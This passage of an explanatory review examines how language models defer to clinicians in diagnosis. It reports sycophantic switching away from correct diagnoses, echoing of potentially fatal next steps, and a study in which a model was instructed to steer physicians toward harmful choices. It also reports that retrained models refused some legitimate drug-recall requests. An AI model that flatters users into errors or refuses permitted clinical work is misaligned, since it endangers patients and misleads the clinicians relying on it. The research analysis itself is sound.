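The result for diagnoses is better evidence of hidden influence than the result for next steps. The researchers measured overlap in diagnoses using only the list in the model's independent analysis, but measured overlap in next steps using the whole reply. The model was instructed to end that reply with a combined plan, labelling each item as its own, the clinician's or both. Some of the clinician's next steps could have counted as overlap because the model openly adopted them in this plan. That is still influence, but the clinician would be able to see it.

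### What happened to accuracy

Expert context helped every variant, raising the share of runs that listed the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points compared with the model working alone. Misleading context reduced that share by an average of 5.4 points, and the reduction was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 variants. The effect varied widely, as the results for six variants show. Some of the figures combine results that the paper reports separately for older and newer cases.

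| Variant | Model alone | With expert context | With misleading context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no extended thinking | 74.3% | 94.5% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 29.8 points, a loss of more than half of its correct answers, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly fell. A hospital that relied only on the average would underestimate the risk with GPT-4o and overestimate it with Gemini 3 Pro.

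Misleading context still affected Gemini 3 Pro. It made the correct diagnosis less likely to appear among the top three in all 21 variants, including those that kept the diagnosis somewhere on the list. In 13 variants, it also significantly reduced how often the correct diagnosis came first. A busy clinician may read only the top of the list, so for the man with chest pain, a model that moves dissection from first place to fifth could do nearly as much harm as one that omits it.

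Misleading context lowered accuracy even though the clinician never argued against the correct diagnosis and only failed to mention it. One possible explanation is that the instructions asked for three to seven diagnoses, so a model that adopted several of the clinician's suggestions might have had to leave out one of its own. Another is that a plan such as giving steroids pointed the model toward a different disease. The experiment changed the diagnoses and the next steps together, so it can't separate their effects.

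### More reasoning, less steering

Several of the models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often set how much they reason. Within the GPT-5 family, misleading context reduced accuracy less when the models reasoned more. The loss was 10.4 points with no reasoning, 5.5 with minimal, 4.3 with low, 2.8 with medium and 1.7 with high.

The comparison between minimal and high reasoning is the least confounded, because the researchers used a separate chat version of GPT-5 for the condition without reasoning. GPT-5's accuracy on its own also rose with more reasoning, from about 75% at the minimal setting to 82.5% at the highest. It may have kept more correct diagnoses partly because its initial reasons for them were better.

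A small amount of reasoning can be worse than none. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 3.1 points without extended thinking, 5.2 with the smallest thinking budget and 0.8 with the largest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also lost more with the smallest budget than with none. More reasoning had a drawback for GPT-5 too, making it less likely to accept a clinician's correct argument.

Lopez and colleagues ran the models in December 2025 and January 2026, and developers have since released successors. The two models that lost the most accuracy, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, were also the oldest, so the successors may be steered less. But that is a guess based on the differences between a few models, and a hospital would have to test the version it uses.

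### Repeating a dangerous plan

A wrong diagnosis harms the patient mainly through what the clinician does about it. Lopez and colleagues therefore also measured harmful echoing, in which the model repeats a dangerous next step that the clinician proposed. The misleading clinicians proposed three to six such steps per case. An experienced clinician read each full case and rated the harm each step could do on a World Health Organization scale. Mild harm needs little or no treatment, moderate harm needs more treatment or a longer hospital stay, and severe harm needs life-saving or other major intervention. The top rating means the step would probably cause or hasten the patient's death.

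A second clinician independently rated 114 of the 259 steps and agreed with the first on 78.1% of them. Where they disagreed, the researchers kept the more severe rating, so a few steps in the upper categories may be rated too severely. The researchers excluded 13 steps rated harmless, leaving 246.

| Harm rating | Echoed in at least one of 20 runs | Echoed in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
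| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

These are averages across the 21 variants. The high figures in the middle column include steps that the model repeated only once in 20 attempts. The last column is more relevant to a clinician, who usually asks once, because it covers the steps that a single reply is more likely than not to repeat. By that measure, the average variant repeated about one in 20 of the potentially fatal steps.

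GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did much worse than the average. GPT-4o repeated 29.6% of the steps in the death category in more than half of its runs, and Llama 3.3 repeated 33.3%. The published percentages imply that these were eight and nine steps out of only 27, so the exact rates are uncertain. The Gemini models were the most resistant to harmful echoing.

Neither more reasoning nor a newer model removes the problem by itself. GPT-5 without reasoning was far more accurate than GPT-4o but still repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once.

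The table may partly reflect models recognising danger and resisting the worst suggestions, but it counts every match, including steps the model would have recommended anyway. Milder steps, such as an extra scan or a course of antibiotics, are also more common in ordinary care, so a model might propose them for a difficult case without any prompting. The paper reports a figure for harmful steps as a whole that subtracts what the model would have recommended anyway. Its breakdown by severity does not, so it mixes the effect of steering with the model's own poor recommendations.

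The models that copied the largest share of harmful steps also copied the largest share of helpful ones. With expert context, GPT-4o repeated 95.8% of the expert's next steps in more than half of its runs, and Llama 3.3 repeated 93.5%. The Gemini models repeated between 51% and 55%. GPT-4o and Llama seem to have repeated whatever the clinician proposed, largely regardless of whether it was a good idea. A clinician who tried GPT-4o only on cases where the plan was sound would find that it agreed with them and was accurate.

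### Did the expert's reasoning help the models think?

The 20-point gain from expert context is weaker evidence for giving models the clinician's view than it seems, because the expert's list included the correct diagnosis. A program that copied the list without using any information about the patient would have scored 100%.

The results suggest that copying accounts for a good part of the gain from expert context. Working alone, Gemini 3 Pro was far more accurate than GPT-4o (78.9% against 56.6%), but with expert context GPT-4o was more accurate (91.7% against 88.1%). Both models read the same advice, so GPT-4o probably overtook Gemini 3 Pro by copying more of it. The score with expert context therefore partly measures how readily a model repeats what it reads.

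Expert context also made all 21 variants more likely to rank the correct diagnosis first. Copying alone doesn't easily explain this, because the expert's list contained several candidates. In the pernicious anaemia case, the correct one was not at the top, so a model that ranked it first had to choose it over the others. People can likewise recognise an answer they failed to think of themselves. Lopez and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from both reasoning and copying, and that a study can't measure how much each contributed if the model is shown the correct answer.

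Whether the model copied the clinician's hypothesis or reached it independently may not matter much to the patient if the correct diagnosis ends up on the list, but it matters a great deal to a clinician who wants a second opinion. If a clinician already suspects dissection and the model returns dissection, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that copies would have returned almost any other suspicion too.

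Lam, Calvo Latorre, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance in solving complex clinical cases*. They used 35 consecutive cases from the same Massachusetts General Hospital series, dated November 2023 to September 2024, and five models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. Resident physicians (doctors still in specialist training) wrote differential diagnoses without AI, and the researchers then gave those lists to the models. When the researchers pooled several physicians' lists, the models named the correct diagnosis more often and ranked it first more often.

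Real physicians with gaps in their knowledge wrote these lists, so nobody had planted the correct diagnosis in them. But pooling the lists makes it more likely that at least one includes the correct diagnosis, which helps a model that copies from them. Pooling may also dilute individual mistakes, because doctors who make mistakes may make different ones, so no single wrong idea dominates the prompt.

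When the researchers gave one model a single physician's list, which is closer to ordinary practice, its performance sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. This fits Lopez and colleagues' finding that the effect of the clinician's input depended on whether it included the correct answer. The man with chest pain has one clinician, who suspects a heart attack. The favourable result from pooled opinions has little bearing on his case unless several doctors write down what they think before any of them consults the model.

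### Constructed mistakes and real ones

In the main experiment, a medical student drafted the misleading plans and an experienced clinician reviewed them. Real mistakes could be less harmful, since few doctors would propose several dangerous steps for one patient. They could also steer a model more strongly, because a doctor who has anchored on a heart attack may mention nothing else, while the constructed clinicians listed a broad range of reasonable diagnoses and left out only the correct one.

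Another problem is that the journal had published the cases, so some models may have memorized the answers in training, which should make them harder to mislead. Lopez and colleagues compared cases from before and after each model's training cut-off and found that the models did not consistently score higher on the older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks like an exception. Without extended thinking, it named the correct diagnosis in about 75% of runs on the older cases, whether or not the context was misleading. On the newer cases, misleading context lowered its score from 66.0% to 58.5%. This would be expected if the model had memorized some of the older cases, though the newer ones may also have been harder. If it had memorized them, its average loss of 3.2 points understates how easily a clinician could mislead it about a new patient.

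GPT-5's resistance at high reasoning probably isn't due to having memorized the cases, because it lost only about half a point on those published after its training cut-off. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 couldn't have memorized any of the cases, which were all published after their training ended.

Lopez and colleagues addressed both problems with a second set of cases, which used real clinicians' unedited answers. The answers came from *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, in which Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested ways for clinicians and an AI model to work together on diagnosis. There were 92 answers, given by 28 clinicians to six cases. The cases were based on real patients and had never been publicly released, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. In 25 of the answers, the clinician had missed the correct diagnosis and left out the steps needed to reach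 it. Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o each of these 25 answers, along with the case, 20 times.

Across those 500 runs, GPT-4o named the correct diagnosis 96% of the time when it worked alone and 61% of the time after reading the clinician's answer. This 35-point drop is slightly larger than the 29.8-point drop with the constructed mistakes, so testing with constructed mistakes doesn't seem to have overestimated the danger, at least for this model.

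However, nearly all of the loss came from one case. Five of the six cases had produced at least one misleading answer. In three of those five, GPT-4o named the correct diagnosis every time, with or without the clinician's input. With that input, its accuracy fell from 100% to 77.5% in the fourth case and from 90.0% to 2.2% in the fifth.

How hard a case was for clinicians doesn't fully explain the difference. Nine of the 14 clinicians missed the diagnosis in the case where GPT-4o's performance collapsed, but eight of 12 missed it in one of the cases where its performance held steady. There are too few cases to estimate how often the collapse would occur in a hospital. The researchers didn't test newer models on these cases because GPT-4o already answered them almost perfectly on its own, leaving little room for a stronger model to improve.

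The drop still matters for those nine clinicians, who had missed the diagnosis and could have benefited from a second opinion. GPT-4o would have named the diagnosis in nine runs out of ten if they had given it only the case. After reading their answers, it named the diagnosis in four runs out of 180.

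## How models respond when a clinician argues back

Suppose the model has the full case and ranks aortic dissection first. The clinician replies that the pain is typical of a heart attack and that they have seen a hundred cases like it. That reply contains no new finding, so a good model would keep dissection first and point again to the arm pressures. If the clinician had instead reported a normal scan of the aorta, a good model would change its answer.

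A model is sycophantic if it gives way to clinicians whether they are right or wrong. A single conversation can't establish this, because the clinician may have given the model a good reason to change its answer. Researchers have to compare how often the model changes its answer when the clinician is right and when the clinician is wrong.

### Corrigibility and resilience

Lopez and colleagues make this comparison with two rates. Corrigibility is the share of initially wrong model answers that become right after a correct argument. (In AI safety research, the word usually means, more broadly, that a system lets people correct it or shut it down.) Resilience is the share of initially right answers that stay right after a wrong argument.

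Neither rate means much alone. A program that ignored the patient and repeated the last diagnosis anyone typed would have a corrigibility of 100%, but it would never catch a clinician's error. A program that never changed its answer, even when a scan showed it was wrong, would have a resilience of 100%.

The researchers measured both rates by continuing conversations from their experiment with the journal's difficult cases. They used only runs that had no misleading context and in which the model's list included the correct diagnosis. They then asked the model to pick the most likely diagnosis from its list. The share of runs in which the model picked correctly ranged from 38.1% for Llama 3.3 to 68.0% for Gemini 3 Flash with high reasoning.

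The simulated clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had picked wrongly, and for a wrong one if it had picked correctly. The wrong diagnoses had three levels of plausibility. The most plausible were ones that the journal's experts had found hard to dismiss. Next were ones that the experts had considered but thought unlikely, for instance because the findings contradicted them. The least plausible were ones that only an inexperienced clinician would raise. For the man with chest pain, these might be, in that order, a heart attack, a collapsed lung when the X-ray shows both lungs expanded, and a pulled muscle. The clinician gave reasons that fitted the case, but the researchers also had it assert the most plausible wrong diagnoses without giving reasons.

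The table shows how often six variants switched to the clinician's diagnosis when the clinician gave reasons. The wrong diagnoses here are the most plausible ones.

| Variant | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 80B Instruct | 93.5% | 74.6% | 18.9 |
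| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5.3 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 nearly always agree with a clinician who argues back, so the clinician learns almost nothing from their agreement. Qwen3 Thinking has the opposite problem, since it rarely changes its answer. GPT-5 without reasoning was the best of the six models at distinguishing right arguments from wrong ones, but it still gave up nearly half of its correct answers.

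The most plausible wrong diagnoses caused more switching than the other two kinds in 20 of the 21 variants, all but Llama 3.3. Even GPT-4o switched less often as the diagnoses became less plausible, from 97.0% to 88.8% to 78.5%. But it still accepted more than three-quarters of the diagnoses that an experienced clinician would not have raised.

Lopez and colleagues conclude that more reasoning made GPT-5 more dogmatic, with corrigibility falling from 86.4% to 26.3% and resilience rising from 54.3% to 93.8%. But the amount of reasoning seems to have mattered little, since all the GPT-5 variants that reason switched in 26.3% to 27.5% of runs when the clinician was right and in 5.6% to 7.3% when the clinician was wrong. Almost all of the change was between these variants and the one without reasoning, a separate chat version of GPT-5, so differences in how OpenAI trained the two versions could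 also explain it.

The two rates also come from different cases, because a model can only be corrected on cases it got wrong. A strong model's errors may be on the cases where the wrong diagnosis looks most convincing, which would lower its corrigibility. The correct diagnosis was always on the model's list, so the experiment did not test whether a clinician can persuade a model to accept a diagnosis it had not listed.

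### Which model is better depends on who is usually right

A hospital choosing between a model that yields and a model that holds firm needs to know how often its clinicians are right when they and the model disagree. Call that share p, and assume that in the remaining disagreements the model is right. (This leaves out cases where both are wrong.) With corrigibility C and resilience R, the share of disagreements in which the model's answer is right after the argument is:

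p × C + (1 − p) × R

The next table applies this formula to 100 disagreements, using the rates from Lopez and colleagues. The values of p are invented.

| Clinician right at the start | GPT-4o right after the argument | GPT-5, no reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32 | 64 | 74 |
| 60 | 61 | 74 | 53 |
| 80 | 81 | 80 | 40 |

Each of the three models is best in one row. To find where two models are equally good, let ΔR be the firmer model's advantage in resilience and ΔC the more yielding model's advantage in corrigibility. The break-even point is:

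p* = ΔR ÷ (ΔR + ΔC)

For GPT-4o and GPT-5 with high reasoning, ΔR is 0.938 − 0.030 = 0.908 and ΔC is 1.000 − 0.263 = 0.737, so p* is about 0.55. GPT-5's final answer is therefore correct more often than GPT-4o's if clinicians are right in fewer than about 55% of the disagreements, and less often if they are right in more.

Above that point, GPT-4o's advantage is very small. When clinicians are initially right in 80 of 100 disagreements, GPT-4o ends up right in 81. In the middle row, clinicians who always adopted the final answer of GPT-5 without reasoning would go from 60 right to 74, because that model accepts correct arguments much more often than wrong ones. In the bottom row, clinicians who always adopted the answer of GPT-5 with high reasoning would fall from 80 right to 40. However, a model that holds to a wrong answer does harm only if it persuades the clinician.

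The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful, which they aren't for the man with chest pain. If the model keeps a wrong diagnosis of dissection, he gets an unnecessary scan and his heart attack treatment starts later. If it drops a correct diagnosis of dissection, he may get a drug that kills him. If dropping a correct diagnosis is ten times as harmful as keeping a wrong one, we multiply ΔR by ten, which moves the break-even point to about 92%. The firmer model is then preferable unless clinicians are right in nearly all the disagreements.

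The value of p will differ between hospitals and between kinds of case. It should also fall as models improve, because a more accurate model will be right in more of the disagreements. A specialist unit with an older model might therefore want it to change its answer when challenged, while a clinic staffed by trainees with a stronger model might want it to keep its answer.

### Arguments without reasons

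Busy clinicians are more likely to type "No, it's his heart" than to list their reasons. Leaving out the reasons makes the clinician less persuasive to some models and more persuasive to others. GPT-5, run without reasoning, gave up 45.7% of its correct answers when a plausible wrong diagnosis came with reasons and 16.5% when it came without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a smaller effect in the same direction as Sonnet (33.9% with reasons and 44.2% without), which disappeared at its larger thinking budgets.

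The cause is unknown. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the Claude models may examine an argument critically when given one, but treat a bare assertion as the judgement of an authority. Their experiment can't test this. It also can't show whether Sonnet 4.5 gives way to correct bare assertions as readily as to wrong ones, because the correct arguments always came with reasons.

A much larger experiment found a similar pattern in other models. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and 500 health questions from US government websites. For each question they wrote one false claim and varied who made it, what evidence came with it and when it appeared. After a correct answer, a false claim without a source changed the model's answer in 8.69% of trials. This fell to 6.63% when the claim cited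 a made-up journal article and to 5.67% when it cited made-up guidelines.

When the false claim was already in the opening question, fabricated evidence had the opposite effect, raising the rate from 1.99% to 2.53% and 3.08%. A possible explanation is that models examine the user's claim more closely when fake sources arrive after they have answered. In that case, the two models whose written reasoning was analysed devoted more of it to assessing the claim (24.1% of sentences, against 18.2%). But Ping and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The pattern also varied between models, and a single fake article made Qwen2.5 72B give way more often, not less.

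Users who said they were physicians also changed more of the models' correct answers, 9.01% compared with 5.05% for laypeople. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, the odds of a change were 2.62 times as high. Giving a physician's opinion some extra weight is reasonable, because a clinician's hypothesis can count as evidence. It is harder to defend when the model's instructions include the verified answer, as they did in half of the trials. In those trials, the models still abandoned 6.30% of their correct answers.

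These rates are far below those Lopez and colleagues found, probably in part because these questions had one established answer and the journal cases in the Lopez study were hard to diagnose. How often models gave way varied more between questions than between models. The percentages from either study are therefore a poor guide to how often the same model would give way in a hospital.

### Repeated doubt

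Some clinicians will keep objecting after the first reply. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with four rounds of increasing pressure. The simulated user first expressed mild confusion, then restated a misconception, then offered a personal anecdote, and finally doubted that an AI could be trusted. Across 897 diagnostic cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its original diagnosis through all four rounds 94.2% of the time, GPT-5 83.3%, GPT-4o 38.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 16.1%. Sonnet 4.5 changed more than half of its diagnoses after the first round, when the user had expressed only mild confusion. This is consistent with the other experiment, in which it was susceptible to bare assertions.

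Kim and colleagues count every change of answer as sycophancy, so on these cases a model that corrected a mistake would score worse than one that kept it. They did separate right from wrong answers on a second dataset of 1,000 yes, no or maybe research questions. GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its correct answers and 68.4% of its incorrect ones. Every model except Sonnet 4.5 abandoned correct answers at a higher rate than incorrect ones.

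The OpenAI models tended to choose "maybe" and keep it, since a hedge is hard to argue against. If many of those hedges were wrong, that alone would make wrong answers last longer than correct ones. This may explain the pattern without the more alarming possibility that models defend their mistakes more firmly than their correct answers.

The imbalance is also the opposite of what Lopez and colleagues found, where models mostly switched more often when their own answers were wrong. In that experiment, the clinician's correct arguments gave reasons that supported the right answer, whereas the pressure in Kim and colleagues' test came mostly from doubt and anecdote. Models may be fairly good at recognising a sound argument but poor at identifying which of their own answers to keep.

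### When the model has no diagnosis to defend

Sometimes the right response is that none of the diagnoses suggested so far fits. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether 17 models could keep giving that answer. They presented the options of multiple-choice medical questions one at a time, and at each turn the model could keep its answer or switch to the new option.

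GPT-5.2, accessed in January 2026, was good at keeping correct diagnoses. On difficult cases from a medical journal, its accuracy was only 2.3 points lower when the options arrived one by one than when it saw them all at once. When the researchers removed the correct option, making "none of the above" the right answer, presenting the wrong suggestions one by one lowered its accuracy by 29.5 points.

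In a further test, models that had correctly answered "none of the above" received one more suggestion, either right or wrong. They often accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, which reached 50%. If a clinician suggests a heart attack to an undecided model, whether the model agrees may therefore depend little on whether the suggestion is correct. However, the test used exam-style options with no argument attached, and a clinician's reasons might help the model tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

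### Requests with a false premise

A clinician can also put pressure on a model without disagreeing with it, by asking for something that only makes sense if a false belief is true, such as the dose of blood thinner for a heart attack the patient isn't having. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested such requests using drugs with two names, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen. They asked five models to write a persuasive letter saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic instead, although the two are the same drug.

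GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama 3 8B wrote it for 47. Llama 3 70B refused most often, but in fewer than half of the cases. Lack of knowledge can't explain these results, because earlier work by the group had found that the models could match the names almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues attribute the results to training that favours helpfulness over logical consistency.

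The 100% result is limited evidence about diagnosis because the test asked for a persuasive letter. A model that writes one might still give correct advice to someone who asks whether the drugs differ. The premise can also be reasonable, since a manufacturer might recall a contaminated batch of one brand. All five models are also old by late 2026. But the experiment shows that a model can have the relevant fact and not use it when the user's request assumes the opposite.

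### Where the tendency comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and train a second model to predict those preferences. They then train the LLM to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the LLM learns to agree. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of the method, adds that sycophancy may also be an extreme form of helpfulness, because an answer seems more helpful when it assumes the user is right.

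*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* reports that Sharma and colleagues found the behaviour in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task, and concluded that it probably reflects how developers train such models. That it is so widespread is part of the evidence for this explanation, but it is only suggestive, because the assistants had more in common than this one training method. For example, they had all learned from human writing, in which people often defer to doctors.

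Experiments that change a model's training provide stronger evidence. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (*Nature*, 2026), cited by Ping and colleagues, report that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. To make GPT-4o mini less sycophantic, Chen and colleagues trained it on 300 examples of a model handling the illogical drug requests correctly. Its refusal rate on similar requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples rose from 12% to 100%.

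These results make it likely that training has a large effect on sycophancy, but they don't establish that human preferences are the main cause. They also can't explain why one model gives way to bare assertions and another to reasons. GPT-4o gave up 97% of its correct answers in response to the same kind of argument that led GPT-5 with high reasoning, a model from the same company, to give up 6%. A general account of preference training leaves most of that difference unexplained.

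Training a model to agree less can also make it refuse when it should help. Chen and colleagues gave their retrained models 20 legitimate requests, half of them based on real drug safety recalls. GPT-4o mini complied with 15 and Llama 3 8B with 12. The researchers consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals. Twenty requests are too few for a precise rate, but refusing a quarter or more of legitimate requests would be a serious problem in a clinic, where doctors need the model to accept real recalls.

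## How clinicians use and misuse the model's advice

A wrong answer from the model harms the man with the torn aorta only if the clinician acts on it, and a correct one helps him only if the clinician reads it and takes it seriously.

### When trust becomes automation bias

Automation bias is too little scrutiny of a machine's output. It can lead a clinician to act on wrong advice (an error of commission), for example by giving this man a blood thinner because the model recommended one. It can also lead a clinician to miss something because it wasn't in the machine's output (an error of omission). If the model's list leaves out dissection, a clinician who might have thought of it without the model may assume the list is complete.

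Following wrong advice can be reasonable. If a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases and a clinician working alone is right in 80, a clinician who always follows the tool will make five errors instead of 20. That is sensible as long as nothing about those five patients gave a reason to doubt the tool. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* accordingly defines a commission error as following incorrect advice despite having clinical information that contradicts it. The clinician in the chest pain case has such information, because the arm pressures are in the chart.

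Clinicians anchor on the model's advice more because of when they see it than because they trust machines. A clinician who reads "heart attack" before thinking about the case may stay close to that diagnosis, as doctors do with a colleague's guess. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement. One of the researchers calls this "a form of automation bias", so anchoring and automation bias overlap in practice.

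Two hypothetical changes help separate the possible causes. In the first, a colleague replaces the model and tells the clinician in the same words that this is a heart attack. If the advice misleads the clinician just as often, the cause is a general willingness to take advice. In the second, the clinician writes down a diagnosis before seeing the model's advice. If the advice now misleads less often, anchoring caused some of the original harm. If neither change makes any difference, the clinician may be trusting advice that is usually right, and it then matters whether the chart contained a reason for doubt.

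Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, carried out the first half of this experiment. They showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short description of the patient and diagnostic advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received wrong advice on two cases.

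Both groups diagnosed far less accurately when the advice was wrong, and the advice's supposed source did not significantly affect their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it about as much either way. Asking doctors whether they trust AI may therefore reveal little about how they will use it.

Physicians varied widely in how often they made the wrong diagnosis when the advice was wrong. Among those in internal and emergency medicine, 42% did so every time and 17% never did. For radiologists, both figures were about 28%. But each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, and nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice, so some physicians who seem easily misled may just have found those two cases hard.

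### Early experiments with wrong suggestions

Sánchez's review treats a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias in diagnosis. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives these results:

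| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of this trust was reasonable. A common way to estimate a success rate from a short record, with no prior opinion about the rate, is to add one to the successes and two to the attempts. After ten correct suggestions out of ten, that gives 11 ÷ 12, or 92%. The readers had no reason to expect the tool to be right in only 28 of the next 40 cases (70%). But they also had the images, and when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, so the images must have contained evidence against many of the wrong suggestions.

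The table overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions because its baseline is readings where the suggestion was right and may have helped. It also does not show how often a real product would be wrong.

A smaller study examined errors of omission. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that the readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had failed to mark when they worked without the prompts, and 39% when they worked with them. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, so readers would meet this problem less often in ordinary screening. The equivalent for a clinician using an LLM is a differential diagnosis that lists five sensible conditions but omits dissection.

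In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians detect a bad model. They gave 457 US clinicians vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked about three possible causes. Unlike the mammography comparison, this study had a baseline without AI, and clinicians' accuracy there was 73.0%. Predictions from an ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while those from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model's predictions came with images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced them, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline. The 2.2-point improvement could be due to chance, so the explanations did not reliably alert clinicians to the bias.

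### Wrong advice from an LLM

These experiments used short predictions or labels attached to an image. An LLM can give several paragraphs of reasons for a wrong diagnosis, which a clinician may find more persuasive. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026.

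The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

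Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages include three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the adjusted loss on the three flawed cases was about twice as large, at 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The flawed advice presumably had little effect on the others, so the loss was probably even larger among physicians who read it.

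The trial measures how much wrong advice reduces physicians' accuracy. It can't show whether physicians do better or worse with a model than without one, because both groups had ChatGPT. It also can't show that the training failed, because there was no untrained group. Half of the recommendations were wrong by design, and these planted errors may differ from the ones a model makes by itself. Even so, errors that the physicians should have been able to spot made them less accurate, although they were free to ignore the advice and had learned to be critical of it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested one possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

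A model that steers users towards a wrong answer throughout a conversation can mislead even specialists. In the preprint *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians who treat critically ill patients with brain injury or disease worked through cases from their field with an AI model. The physicians did not know that the researchers had instructed the model to steer each of them towards the correct options in one condition and towards harmful ones in the other.

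Physicians made harmful decisions at 2% of the targeted decision points with the helpful version and at 49% with the harmful one. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%, and more experienced physicians were not clearly less affected. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. These figures don't show how often an ordinary model's mistakes would mislead physicians, because an ordinary model is not instructed to keep pushing towards a harmful target. But they suggest that expertise alone is not enough to detect bad advice.

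There is less evidence from real consultations, and it is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that checked whether physicians were copying an LLM's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment. The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. But the notes would also be similar if the chatbot mostly agreed with the physicians. Since the check covered notes in general, it can't show what physicians do in the few cases where the advice is wrong.

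### Wrong labels and patients' outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether clinicians correct for a bad tool by watching what happens to their patients. They ran two experiments with 223 people, recruited through an online survey platform, who said they were working doctors.

Participants treated a fictitious disease in 60 imaginary patients, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. Participants decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

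At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Patients given the drug | Effectiveness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "high sensitivity" | 89.3% | 69.5 |
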